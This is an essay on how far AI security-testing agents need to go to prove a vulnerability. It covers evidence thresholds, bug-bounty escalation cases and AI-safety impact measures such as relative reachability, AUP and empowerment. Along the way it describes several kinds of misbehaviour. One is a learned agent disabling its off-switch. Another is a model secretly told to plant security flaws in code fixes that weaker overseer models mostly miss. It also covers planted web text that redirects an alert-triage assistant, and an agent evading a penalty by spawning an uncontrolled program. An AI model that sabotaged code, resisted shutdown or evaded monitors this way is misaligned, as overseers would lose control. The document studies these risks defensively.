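The agents worked harder when they met false failures. The median SQL injection run contained 14 more actions than its paired run, and 9 more repeats of earlier actions. This extra work couldn't help while the agent kept to the usual attacks, because the software disguised every success, making a failure equally likely whether or not the flaw was real. Each failure had a likelihood ratio of 1, so no number of them should have changed the agent's opinion. Doubling the time limit in a further 18 pairs didn't restore the proof either.

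An agent could have got through by writing the same request in an unusual way, which the software did not recognise. In 19 of the 75 runs the agent switched to another form of attack, another page or an independent check, but it never recovered the proof. The instructions had told the agents to treat every reply as untrusted, so a warning alone was not enough. A limit of 40 tool calls may have cut some searches short. On a live system, those extra attacks would have put the owner's service at risk, and nobody would have learned anything from them.

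### How many records show severity

Claims about a leak's severity are often about how much data it exposes, and people tend to assume that proving a large leak requires taking a lot of data. Suppose the clinic's agent changes the number in a web address and sees one stranger's test results, and the clinic replies that the problem may affect only a few old files.

The agent can answer with a random sample. If it picks 59 records at random and can read all of them, it can claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of the records are readable. If a smaller share were readable, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be less than 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, which is 4.8 per cent. In general, to support the claim that at least a share *p* is readable, the agent needs the smallest *n* for which

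$$p^{\,n} \le 0.05.$$

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Records needed, if all are readable |
|---|---|
| At least half are readable | 5 |
| At least 90% | 29 |
| At least 95% | 59 |
| At least 99% | 299 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 |

The total number of records hardly matters, so 59 would be enough for a clinic with 10,000 patients or one with a million. Copying 10,000 records from a much larger database would raise the supported share from 95 per cent to 99.97, but the difference would probably not change any decision the clinic's managers make. They would probably act on a claim of "at least half", which takes five records to support.

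The sample has to be random. The first 59 records in the system probably belong to the oldest patients, and testing those would not answer the clinic's objection about old files. The agent should also fix its plan beforehand. If it wants to allow for one refusal, it needs 93 records instead of 59. Sequential tests, which let an agent check its results as it goes and sometimes stop early, require different calculations.

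Even if the claim requires a sample of fifty-nine test results, the agent shouldn't open that many strangers' results if there is another way. CISA's model policy would have required it to stop at the first. The agent might do less harm by giving the clinic a random list of addresses and letting staff who are already allowed to see the files try them from an ordinary patient's account. It could also request only each page's headers, which usually show whether the server would allow the full request but don't include any results.

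### One surprising output from an AI system

Ordinary software usually gives the same answer to the same request, so one success at the clinic's search box is good evidence that the next attempt will work. AI models are less consistent. Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue that a single unexpected output "does not automatically establish penetration". The tester also has to show that an attacker could realistically have caused the output, and that it defeated something the system was meant to do.

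One example is an AI assistant that sorts security alerts for a company. An attacker puts text on a web page that the assistant will later read, telling it to treat a serious alert as a false alarm. The tester first runs the alert without the planted text to check that the assistant rates it as serious. Without this check, nobody could tell the attack from an ordinary mistake. The tester then adds the text, repeats the run many times and records how often the rating changes.

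One run is weak evidence of how often an attack works. Under the sampling formula with *n* equal to 1, a success supports only the claim that the attack works at least 5 per cent of the time. It supports even less if the tester tried 200 different texts and reported the one that worked.

But some claims don't need a frequency. One well-controlled success may be enough to show that the assistant can be tricked at all. Attackers can also try again, and a trick that works on average once in a hundred attempts has a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in the next hundred. Allahbakhsh and colleagues allow for this by letting a tester grade a finding as a confirmed penetration, one that depends on particular settings, or an influence on the system that has not yet defeated its purpose. Model errors that involve no attacker go in a separate category. These grades let a tester report a few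 runs honestly, which matters on a live assistant, where every repeat might hide a real alert.

### Reviewers who reject a true report

Agents also go further than they need to because an audience has turned them away. In 2013 Khalil Shreateh, a Palestinian researcher, found that he could post on any Facebook user's page, including private ones. *Facebook Slaps Researcher Who Hacked Zuckerberg's Wall* (Schwartz, 2013) describes how he reported this twice and sent a link to a post he had made on the page of a friend of Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder. The reviewers couldn't see the post because they had no access to that page, and they replied that "this is not a bug". Shreateh then posted on Zuckerberg's own page, and a Facebook engineer contacted him within minutes.

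The post on Zuckerberg's page was hardly better evidence of the flaw than the earlier one, but the people who had to be convinced could see it. Facebook refused to pay Shreateh because he had broken its terms. Cluley's *Facebook admits mistakes, but still won’t pay out to researcher* reports that Facebook's security chief, Joe Sullivan, conceded that the team should have told Shreateh it lacked the detail to reproduce the problem. Sullivan also said that Shreateh could have used a test account, or sent a video like the one he later published. So Shreateh could have convinced Facebook without doing harm, but Facebook hadn't told him how.

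A clearer explanation can be enough to convince an audience. In *a bug worth 4200$*, Filippo recalls that Facebook dismissed a report about a privacy flaw, probably in part because the report explained it badly. Facebook confirmed the flaw and paid $4,200 after Filippo supplied a real-world example.

More evidence that a flaw exists won't help if the reviewer already believes it exists but doesn't think it matters. In 2024 a 15-year-old researcher who signs as daniel told Zendesk, whose software handles customer support for other companies, that outsiders could read its clients' support tickets. In a reply quoted in CX Today's *Hacker Exposes Zendesk Security Flaw, Accesses Confidential Customer Info*, Zendesk agreed this was "a serious matter" but rejected the report because the attack relied on forged email, which its bounty rules excluded. Daniel then combined the flaw with weaknesses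 elsewhere to get into companies' private Slack workspaces, repeated this across hundreds of vulnerable systems and began warning the companies one by one.

Zendesk came back for the details and eventually fixed the flaw. It paid Daniel nothing, saying he had told the affected companies about it, but those companies and others paid him more than $50,000 in total. Other researchers could reasonably conclude that escalating pays. To prove severity, Daniel needed only one company that agreed to the test. Checking hundreds helped him find out whom to warn, but he could have warned companies that they might be affected without breaking in.

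### Rewards that rise with the damage shown

Bounties can encourage escalation even when the reviewer is helpful. Kraken pays from $500 for a minor flaw to $1.5 million for the most serious. Apple announced in October 2025 that it would pay up to $2 million, before bonuses, for a complete exploit chain that takes over a device remotely, and proportionally less for single links. It bases the reward on "the demonstrated outcome" and has built flags into its systems that prove how far an exploit got. This does little harm at Apple, because researchers can attack their own phones. When the target is a live database that belongs to someone else, a similar pay scale rewards researchers for going further into other people's data.

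A bounty also rewards exaggeration. In a talk covered by the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg blamed the dream of a large payment: "that's why every report is labeled critical." The curl project ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving too many worthless reports, then returned to HackerOne in March. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities then recovered to about 15 or 16 per cent, although nearly every report now showed signs of AI help.

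Paying by severity causes the most trouble when the owner and the researcher disagree about how severe a flaw is. In 2015 Facebook paid Wes Wineberg $2,500 for a flaw that let him run commands on a server belonging to its subsidiary Instagram. Wineberg had also used keys from that server to open a store of Instagram's technical data. Engadget's *Facebook accuses bug hunter of unethical behavior* (2015) reported that he said he had reached "basically all" of Instagram's secret keys, and that Facebook refused to pay for these later findings. Its security chief, Alex Stamos, argued that taking the data did not help Facebook understand or fix the problem. eWeek also quoted him pointing out that such keys are supposed to open such stores.

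Stamos was right that it isn't a new flaw when a key gives the access it was meant to give. But how much a key gives access to affects how serious it was to leave it exposed, and Wineberg couldn't know whether Facebook had taken that into account. Facebook could have checked the extent of that access in its own list of what each key opened, without anyone downloading the contents.

Meta, Facebook's owner, has since moved that work to its own staff. It pays according to the "maximum security impact found internally", so a researcher who proves a flaw exists can be paid for the worst impact Meta's engineers find. Meta's *Terms & conditions* also forbid researchers to test other people's accounts without written consent, even to demonstrate additional risk. Researchers have to trust Meta's assessment, and Meta saves money if it finds little, but researchers gain nothing by breaking into more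 accounts.

An owner can get a similar result by grading flaws by what they would let an attacker do, regardless of what the researcher took. Kraken's scale does this in places. For example, it rates the ability to run arbitrary queries on a live database as critical, with no minimum amount of data. On that scale, the clinic's agent would have a good case for the highest grade as soon as the database returned the sum, before the agent had opened any patient's file.

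## How impact measures work

The formula for minimal sufficient action requires a number, *d*, for each action's impact. The numbers in the clinic table were invented, but AI safety researchers have spent about a decade looking for ways to calculate such numbers. They were working on a different problem, that a powerful AI system might do enormous damage while pursuing a harmless goal, but their work is the most developed attempt to define *d*.

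### Why penalise impact in general

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider goals such as filtering the spam out of an email account. An AI system could achieve this by shutting down the internet. Its designer could forbid that, and then forbid killing people, imprisoning them or making them unhappy. But the list has to grow as the system becomes more capable, and a single omission could be disastrous. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed penalising large changes of every kind instead:

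$$U = u - \lambda d$$

Here *u* is how well the system achieves its goal, *d* is its impact, and λ sets how heavily impact counts. They wanted *u* to have a maximum that the system could nearly reach without much difficulty, so that it would have little to gain from further effort. The evidence threshold in the formula for minimal sufficient action serves the same purpose.

Their baseline is a world in which nobody managed to switch the system on. They would describe that world using millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They would then penalise the system if switching it on made much difference to the probability of any combination of those facts. The facts needn't matter in themselves. The hope is that no system could take over the world without changing some of them.

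Using probabilities keeps the penalty from counting effects the system couldn't predict. For example, the fruit it serves a fickle voter at breakfast might decide a very close election, but the system couldn't have predicted which way. This protection weakens as systems get better at prediction. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that an agent able to foresee the detailed consequences of everything it does may be able to avoid the penalty only by doing nothing.

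A system with no impact would be useless, so Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest exempting a chosen output, such as a single message, though the exemption doesn't make the message safe. A security tester would need such an exemption for its report, which is supposed to make the owner change something.

### States, actions and rewards

Later researchers made impact calculable by using a simplified model of the world called a Markov decision process. At any moment, the modeled world is in one state, which describes everything relevant, such as where a robot is standing and whether a vase is intact. When the agent acts, the world moves to another state (perhaps partly by chance), and the agent receives a reward, a number the designer assigned to states or actions. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In reinforcement learning, the agent uses trial and error to learn a policy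 that earns a lot of reward.

Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, each step of waiting multiplies a reward's worth by 0.9, so 10 points three steps away are worth 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29, now. The value of a state is the highest total discounted reward that the agent can expect to collect from there.

### Relative reachability

Many harmful actions are hard to undo. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned this into a measure by defining how easily an agent in state *x* can reach state *y*:

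$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

*N* is the number of steps the agent takes to reach the state under policy π. If nothing happens by chance, reachability is γ raised to the power of the number of steps in the shortest route. It is 1 if the agent is already in that state and 0 if there is no route.

The simplest penalty would be the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. But that penalty reaches its maximum as soon as there is no way back, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking ninety-nine more. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging over every state *y* in the set of states *S*, and counting how much harder each has become to reach from the current state *x* than it would have been from the baseline state *b*:

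$$d_{RR}(x;b) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\big(R(b;y) - R(x;y),\; 0\big)$$

Suppose a vase can be on a shelf, on a table or in pieces. The robot can move or smash it in one step but can't mend it. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are as follows.

| State to reach | From the shelf (baseline) | From the table | From pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the shelf | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| On the table | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
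| In pieces | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

Moving the vase to the table makes only the shelf state harder to reach, by 0.1, so the impact is 0.1 divided by 3, or about 0.03. Smashing it makes the shelf state harder to reach by 1 and the table state by 0.9, so the impact is 1.9 divided by 3, or about 0.63. The maximum in the formula replaces negative differences with zero, so making the broken state easier to reach does not reduce the impact.

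Calculating this exactly requires comparing every pair of states, and a world of a thousand states has a million pairs. Krakovna and colleagues accepted that the exact measure was impractical for anything much more complex than small grids.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) assumes that designers will get the reward wrong and correct it later. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, they can fix the reward and try again, but if it breaks expensive equipment on the way, the correction comes too late. The paper uses "conservative agency" to mean pursuing the given reward while preserving the ability to pursue other rewards, including the one the designers should have written.

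Nobody can give the agent that correct reward in advance, so Turner and colleagues give it a set of auxiliary goals, which can even be random. They argue that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, spilling paint on the factory floor interferes with almost any goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that protects its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore probably protect its ability to pursue the correct one too.

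For each auxiliary goal *i*, let *Q<sub>i</sub>(x, a)* be the most discounted reward the agent could earn for that goal if it took action *a* now. With ∅ for doing nothing, attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures impact as

$$d_{AUP}(x,a) = \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(x,a) - Q_i(x,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(x,\varnothing)}$$

The top line adds up how much the action changes the agent's prospects for each goal, in either direction. The bottom line is one way to put the result on a standard scale, and it needs auxiliary rewards that are positive. Suppose the robot has three auxiliary goals and these prospects:

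| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Move the vase | Smash the vase | Pick up the storeroom key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display flowers | 10 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Keep the floor clean | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Empty the storeroom | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Total change | 0 | 1 | 13 | 7 |
| Impact (divided by 20) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

If the robot's reward is 1 for a shortcut that smashes the vase and 0.9 for a slower route that disturbs nothing, a penalty strength of 1 reduces the shortcut's reward to 0.35, so the robot takes the slower route. At a strength of 0.1, the shortcut's reward is still 0.935, so the robot smashes the vase.

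Picking up the key has an impact of 0.35, although it makes nothing harder, because Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses. They do this because of the off-switch. An agent that is about to be switched off can pursue none of its goals, so disabling the switch makes it much more able to pursue them. A measure that counted only losses would not penalize the agent for disabling it.

### Choosing the baseline

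Both measures need a baseline, and each of the usual choices gives the agent a reason to do something odd.

The obvious baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. This baseline encourages agents to prevent changes made by others. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a hungry customer will eat a dish when it reaches the end of the belt. Eating can't be undone, so an agent that has to keep the world close to its starting state will take the dish off the belt so the customer can't eat it.

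The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But suppose an agent earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so every moment it stays whole counts as impact. The agent therefore takes the vase off the belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back to break. Researchers call this offsetting. A security tester with this baseline would have a reason to get the flaw it reported reopened, because nobody would have repaired it without the tester.

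Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for saving the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue. But checking only the next step misses delayed harm, since a vase just placed on a belt is still whole one step later. The agent therefore has to simulate what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing, and compare that with doing nothing from the start.

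This baseline also removes the incentive for desirable offsetting. Lindner and colleagues discuss an example in which an agent leaves the house to go shopping, and wind through the open door will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, because the simulation assumes that it does nothing afterwards. Closing the door does not reduce that penalty. Similarly, a tester would get no credit for deleting the test accounts it had created.

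Lindner and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two kinds of offsetting by what caused the effect being offset. The agent should not undo the effects of completing the task, such as the vase being whole, but may reverse what it did along the way, such as opening the door. This requires a reliable causal model and a task with a clear end.

Doing nothing can be dangerous too. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that spilling coffee over the seats has no impact when measured against a crash. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but somebody has to work out that default for each kind of task.

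### Tests in small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested each combination of baseline and measure on small grids, including the sushi and vase problems and a third in which the agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box down is quicker but wedges it permanently in a corner. The simple penalty for losing the ability to return to the baseline state failed on the box problem with every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to take the safe route. With the starting-state baseline, both of these measures made the agent take away the sushi. With the inaction baseline, most versions that penalised moving the vase at all made the agent put it back where it would break. The stepwise inaction baseline avoided both problems.

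These results show what each design encourages under favorable conditions. The agents had a perfect simulator for predicting what would happen if they did nothing. For each problem, Krakovna and colleagues also chose the penalty strength that scored best on what the designer really wanted. A designer who could already measure that would have little need for an impact penalty.

Turner and colleagues used five small grids. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task, and lost 2 on a hidden score if it caused the side effect.

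| Grid | Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Wedging a crate in a corner | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Offset | Saving a vase and then putting it back | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass |

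AUP passed all five with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, and in a separate test five goals were enough. The relative reachability agent it was compared with used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. When Turner and colleagues gave AUP the inaction baseline, it failed Offset, and when they made it count only losses, it failed Correction. They expected relative reachability to pass everything with the design choices they had used for AUP. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about the effects of baselines and of counting gains than about which measure is better.

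The AUP agent that passed Correction also had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead, while a version that learned without a model disabled the off-switch.

### Tests in a larger world

*SafeLife* is a set of puzzles built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. When its designers released *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), they thought both measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. The small grids had dozens of states, while SafeLife has billions, and an agent can disturb a living pattern by walking past it.

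Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP there with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a network to compress what the agent saw into one number, and used that number as the reward for the auxiliary goal. The agent's task was to create grey cells or remove red ones. The agent got no reward for green cells, and the researchers counted disturbance to them as the side effect.

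On the easiest building task, AUP caused 28 per cent of the side effects of PPO, a standard learning method with no impact penalty, and earned more reward. On a version with more green cells, it caused 63 per cent of PPO's side effects and earned less reward. On a task about removing cells, it prevented only a quarter of the side effects. It did best on the one task where new cells kept appearing at random, earning 111 per cent of PPO's reward with 39 per cent of the side effects.

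Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli also tried a naive penalty for any cell that differed from its starting state. On both of the harder tasks without random growth, this penalty led to fewer side effects than AUP but also less reward. Where cells appeared at random, the naive agent wandered and usually earned no reward. AUP's added complexity therefore helped most clearly in an environment that changed by itself, as most real systems do.

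The researchers trained and tested the main agents on the same eight layouts. Side effects tended to increase with more layouts, though AUP still did better than PPO. In the small grids, more auxiliary goals had meant fewer side effects, but here they didn't reliably help, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli couldn't explain why.

### Setting the strength of the penalty

All of these methods subtract a weighted penalty, like the weighted rule under which the agent opened a real patient's file once proof had enough weight. In SafeLife, raising the penalty's weight, λ, too far made the agent stop moving. Setting it too low would let the agent do damage.

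A cautious designer might start with a very high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues thought this looked workable in the small grids. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned that it might not be safe in general, because the useful range could be very narrow. The designer might lower λ a million times while the system did nothing, then skip the useful range in the next step and get dangerous behaviour. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the better actions instead of taking the best, avoids the need to tune λ, but as Krakovna and colleagues note, it provides no measure of side effects.

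Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ while the agent works. A strong AI model proposes several actions, including a cautious default *a*<sub>0</sub>, and gives each a usefulness score *U*. Weaker models, called overseers, score the same actions. The system then takes the action with the highest value of

$$U(x,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \left| q_i(x,a) - q_i(x,a_0) \right|$$

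where *q<sub>i</sub>* is the score from overseer *i*. This is the AUP penalty with overseers' opinions in place of the agent's prospects. That makes it usable with language models, for which nobody can calculate the prospects exactly. But it now measures how differently the overseers rate an action from the default, and an action that they all consider much safer than the default incurs a penalty too.

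After each action, the system learns the loss ℓ, which in the simplest case is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, and updates the strength:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

The target α is the rate of harm the owner will accept, and η sets how fast λ moves. With α at 0.10 and η at 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.27 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.03. Nine harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful one, so λ has no net change when one action in ten is harmful, the rate set by α.

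### What the calibration guarantees

Overman and Bayati prove that after *n* actions the average loss is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar{\lambda} - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}$$

where λ<sub>0</sub> is the starting strength and λ̄ is a strength at which the system always chooses the default. The proof is short. Adding up the updates shows that the average loss can exceed α only if λ has risen. But once λ reaches λ̄ the system takes the default every time and does no harm, so λ can't go more than one step higher. The excess is therefore a fixed amount spread over more and more actions. If λ̄ is 3, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.3, the excess is at most 11 percentage points after 100 actions and 1.1 after 1,000.

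The result holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but only under certain conditions. The default must always be harmless, and at least one overseer must score every other action differently from the default. The numbers of possible states and actions must be finite, and the system must find out after each action whether it did harm. Overman and Bayati show that a limited delay only lengthens the settling-in period, and that random errors in the reports of harm average out. But systematic errors don't average out, so if the reports consistently miss some harm, the true rate of harm can stay above the target.

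The target also permits some harm. λ keeps falling while no harm occurs, so the system will eventually take a harmful action if it looks useful enough. A clinic that set a 5 per cent target for overreach would accept overreach in one action out of 20. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

### Results with language models

The main test used 300 real software problems from SWE-bench Lite, a standard coding benchmark. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough, a medium and a minimal repair, with the minimal one as the default. Half the time on average, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the thorough repair. Ten overseers, all copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each repair after seeing it with four random files from the project.

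The last column below gives the expected share of problems solved if there were no overseers and a weighted coin flip decided between the thorough and minimal repairs, at odds that produced the same rate of sabotage. This column is not from Overman and Bayati.

| Target α | Sabotaged repairs chosen | Problems solved | Solved by a weighted coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always minimal | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
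| 0.01 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The sabotage rate stayed close to the target, as the theory predicts, mostly because of the feedback. But the system never solved more than about four problems in 300 beyond what the coin would have, which suggests that the overseers were poor at telling sabotaged repairs from honest ones. When Overman and Bayati repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models and a target of 10 per cent, the sabotage rate was 12.2 per cent with one overseer and 9.7 per cent with ten.

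The feedback does have one advantage over a coin, which is that nobody has to know the sabotage rate beforehand. In another run, the chance of sabotage jumped from 20 to 80 per cent partway through. With a target of 5 per cent, the calibrated system let through 6.1 per cent during the high-sabotage period. A majority vote of the overseers, with an acceptance threshold that also adapted, let through 18.2 per cent.

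However, the system could adapt only because the experimenters told it after each choice whether the repair was sabotaged. An owner who could quickly find this out would usually remove the flaw.

They also tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with moral choices. In one game, a target of 10 per cent cut the rate of avoidable ethical violations from 21.5 to 10.9 per cent, while the average reward fell from 54 to 49, a drop well within the variation between runs. In another, the same target cut the violation rate from 30 to 8.2 per cent and kept 76 per cent of the reward. The games offer no way to do nothing, so the default was the action with the fewest violations on a list of 13 kinds, from killing to breaking promises, although the designers of impact measures had hoped to avoid writing such lists.

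A last experiment compared the method with AUP at a fixed strength. The agent crossed a grid where wildlife was plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, and a step counted as a violation if it harmed any animal. At almost equal violation rates, the calibrated agent earned a reward of 70 and the fixed-strength agent earned 62. In sample journeys, the calibrated agent harmed fewer animals in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), and slightly more overall. The calibration can only control what the loss records, which in this experiment was whether a step did harm, not how much.

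### Scoring tool calls by whether they can be undone

Other recent work on language-model agents mostly keeps the idea of reversibility but drops the calculation over all states. These agents act by calling tools, such as a function that cancels an order, and a developer can specify in advance how far each call can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into reversibility classes and cites relative reachability as earlier work.

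*POLAR* (2026) scores tool calls from 0 to 1 by how reversible they are. A call that another tool can exactly reverse gets its full weight. If another tool can only compensate for the call, the score falls in proportion to what is lost, so a call with a full weight of 1 and a loss of 0.2 scores 0.8. A call that can be undone only within a limit, such as a deadline, scores 0 once the limit has passed. A call that permanently uses something up or has effects outside the system also scores 0. A guard program can then block calls that are hard to reverse. This method takes much less computation than relative reachability, but someone must first describe every tool correctly.

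Those descriptions may be missing or wrong. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive but treats these labels as hints.

A call can do harm even if it is accurately labeled read-only. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies "trap reads", which prevent the agent from making a change it needs to make and can't be undone within the task. According to its review of earlier work, recent tests of side effects in tool use focus on calls that change something, and count an unnecessary read as a wasted call at most.

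### Large changes that do no harm

The main objection to impact measures is that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system running a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a little toxic waste and another produces a lot of harmless oxygen, so the penalty is lower for the toxic one. Adjusting λ doesn't help, because the system shuts down the plant if λ is high and still chooses the toxic reaction if λ is low. The same penalty would discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

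*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews a more extreme case, in which an AI system calculates that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth and that this will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

The proposed repairs all put some human values back into the measure. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about. In AUP, designers can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what they want to protect. Lindner and colleagues agree that choosing such goals can separate good changes from bad ones, but point out that the designer could get them wrong as easily as the original reward.

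Naiff and Goel propose training the system on people's ratings of how large an impact is. They argue that this is easier than learning what people value. Two people on opposite sides of a war would agree that an invasion was a major event, even if only one of them welcomed it. Where people disagree, the system could use the highest rating anyone gives, since overestimating impact makes it less useful but not less safe. This seems right, but a system trained this way might learn to do things whose impact people underrate.

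Lindner and colleagues also suggest treating a high penalty as a reason to consult the designer. A rough measure could be enough for this, because a false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary question.

Another problem is that relative reachability and AUP both measure the agent's own abilities. Naiff and Goel describe how an agent can get around any penalty on gaining ability by building a second program that it doesn't control and letting that program gain the power instead. Penalties on losing ability don't have this loophole.

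*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which studies how an AI system might learn to care for someone weaker, objects that the options AUP protects are the agent's own. The paper's method first limits harm to the person affected, then chooses among the remaining actions according to that person's goals. Under AUP, the impact of reading a patient's file at the clinic would depend on how it changed the agent's options, and the patient's loss of privacy would count only if the designer had included an auxiliary goal that depended on it.

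## Why access gained and minds changed also count as impact

Nobody designed impact measures for an agent whose job is to prove that it could do harm. The clinic's list is a fair test of these measures because we already know the right answer. At a standard of proof of 0.90, a careful tester reads the planted record and stops.

Suppose AUP has one auxiliary goal, holding a copy of every patient's record, worth 100 points. The agent knows it can get there in three steps, by sending the test request, reading something from the patient table to learn its layout, and then copying everything. With a discount factor of 0.9, the goal is worth 100 × 0.9³, or 72.9, if the agent starts now, and 65.6 if it waits a step first. The penalty for sending the test request is the difference, 7.3, even though the agent hasn't yet read anyone's record.

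The penalty is 8.1 for the second step (81 minus 72.9) and 9 for the copying (90 minus 81). The table adds up the penalties along each course of action. It also gives scores for a version of relative reachability in which Krakovna and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, so a state counts as reachable however many steps it takes. The scores are based on the assumption that the agent can delete anything it has taken and that the clinic has no backup. They exclude the server's logs and the agent's memory.

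| Course of action | AUP, before scaling | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Note the version | 0 | 0 |
| Send the test request | 7.3 | 0 |
| Then read the planted record | 15.4 | 0 |
| Or read one real record | 15.4 | 0 |
| Then copy the database | 24.4 | 0 |
| Or delete the database | 96.4 | Above 0 |

Neither measure scores reading the planted record of a made-up patient as lower impact than reading a real one. Relative reachability counts only lost options, and stealing a copy of the database removes none, since the agent could later erase the copy. Reading the planted record, reading the real record and copying the full database therefore all score zero. AUP ranks copying as worse than reading, but it gives the two records the same score because reading either one brings the agent equally close to copying the rest.

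Scaling makes AUP's result worse. The AUP formula divides each penalty by the value of waiting, which gives the agent the same penalty of 0.11 for adding two numbers in the test request, reading a record and stealing a copy of the database.

### Access the agent never uses

There are reasons to penalise access even if the agent never uses it. Someone else might steal the agent's password or take over the agent, and CISA's model policy forbids persistent command line access even to a tester who does nothing with it. But the clinic's claim is about access. The agent proves that an outsider could read the records by gaining that ability as an outsider, so penalising access also penalises the proof.

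Empowerment is a measure aimed more directly at access. It is the amount of information that an agent's action gives about what happens later. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, calculate it as

$$I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(s_* \mid s_t, a_t)}{P(s_* \mid s_t)}\right]$$

where *s<sub>t</sub>* is the present state, *a<sub>t</sub>* is the action and *s*<sub>\*</sub> is a later state. If an administrator's page turns up later in 80 per cent of runs after a valid password, but in only 40 per cent of runs overall, the ratio is 2 and that outcome contributes one bit.

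To test whether the measure detects access, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a mock shop's admin site, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in with them. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094, which is negative because of the approximation method. Neither step earned the agent any reward. The score therefore rose when the agent gained access, whatever it did next, which could help someone monitor for unexpected access.

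Empowerment has flaws as a measure of impact. On customer-service tasks that were too hard for all the models tested, the smaller ones called tools that didn't exist, and the varied error messages they got back counted as control over the environment. An agent that typed nonsense into the clinic's search box might look powerful for the same reason. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment also depends too much on how the designer encodes the agent's actions.

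A better rule would separate access that the agent reveals from access that it keeps. The flaw in the search box was open to everyone before the test and disappears when the clinic repairs it. A password copied during the test, or a new administrator's account, may still work after the repair. The agent only needs to reveal access to prove its claim, so a penalty for keeping access would rarely get in the way.

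### What the agent knew beforehand

The penalty of 7.3 applies to an agent that knew the whole route and was certain it would work. Such an agent was able to copy the records before it did anything, so the test request saves it one step. AUP worked this way in the small grids, where the planning agents had perfect models.

Testers are seldom in that position. Suppose the agent doesn't know that the search box leads to the patient table. It values the copying goal at 0 whether it sends the request or waits, so the predicted penalty is also 0. When the agent learns the route from the reply, it has only two steps left, reading and copying, so its estimate rises to 81.

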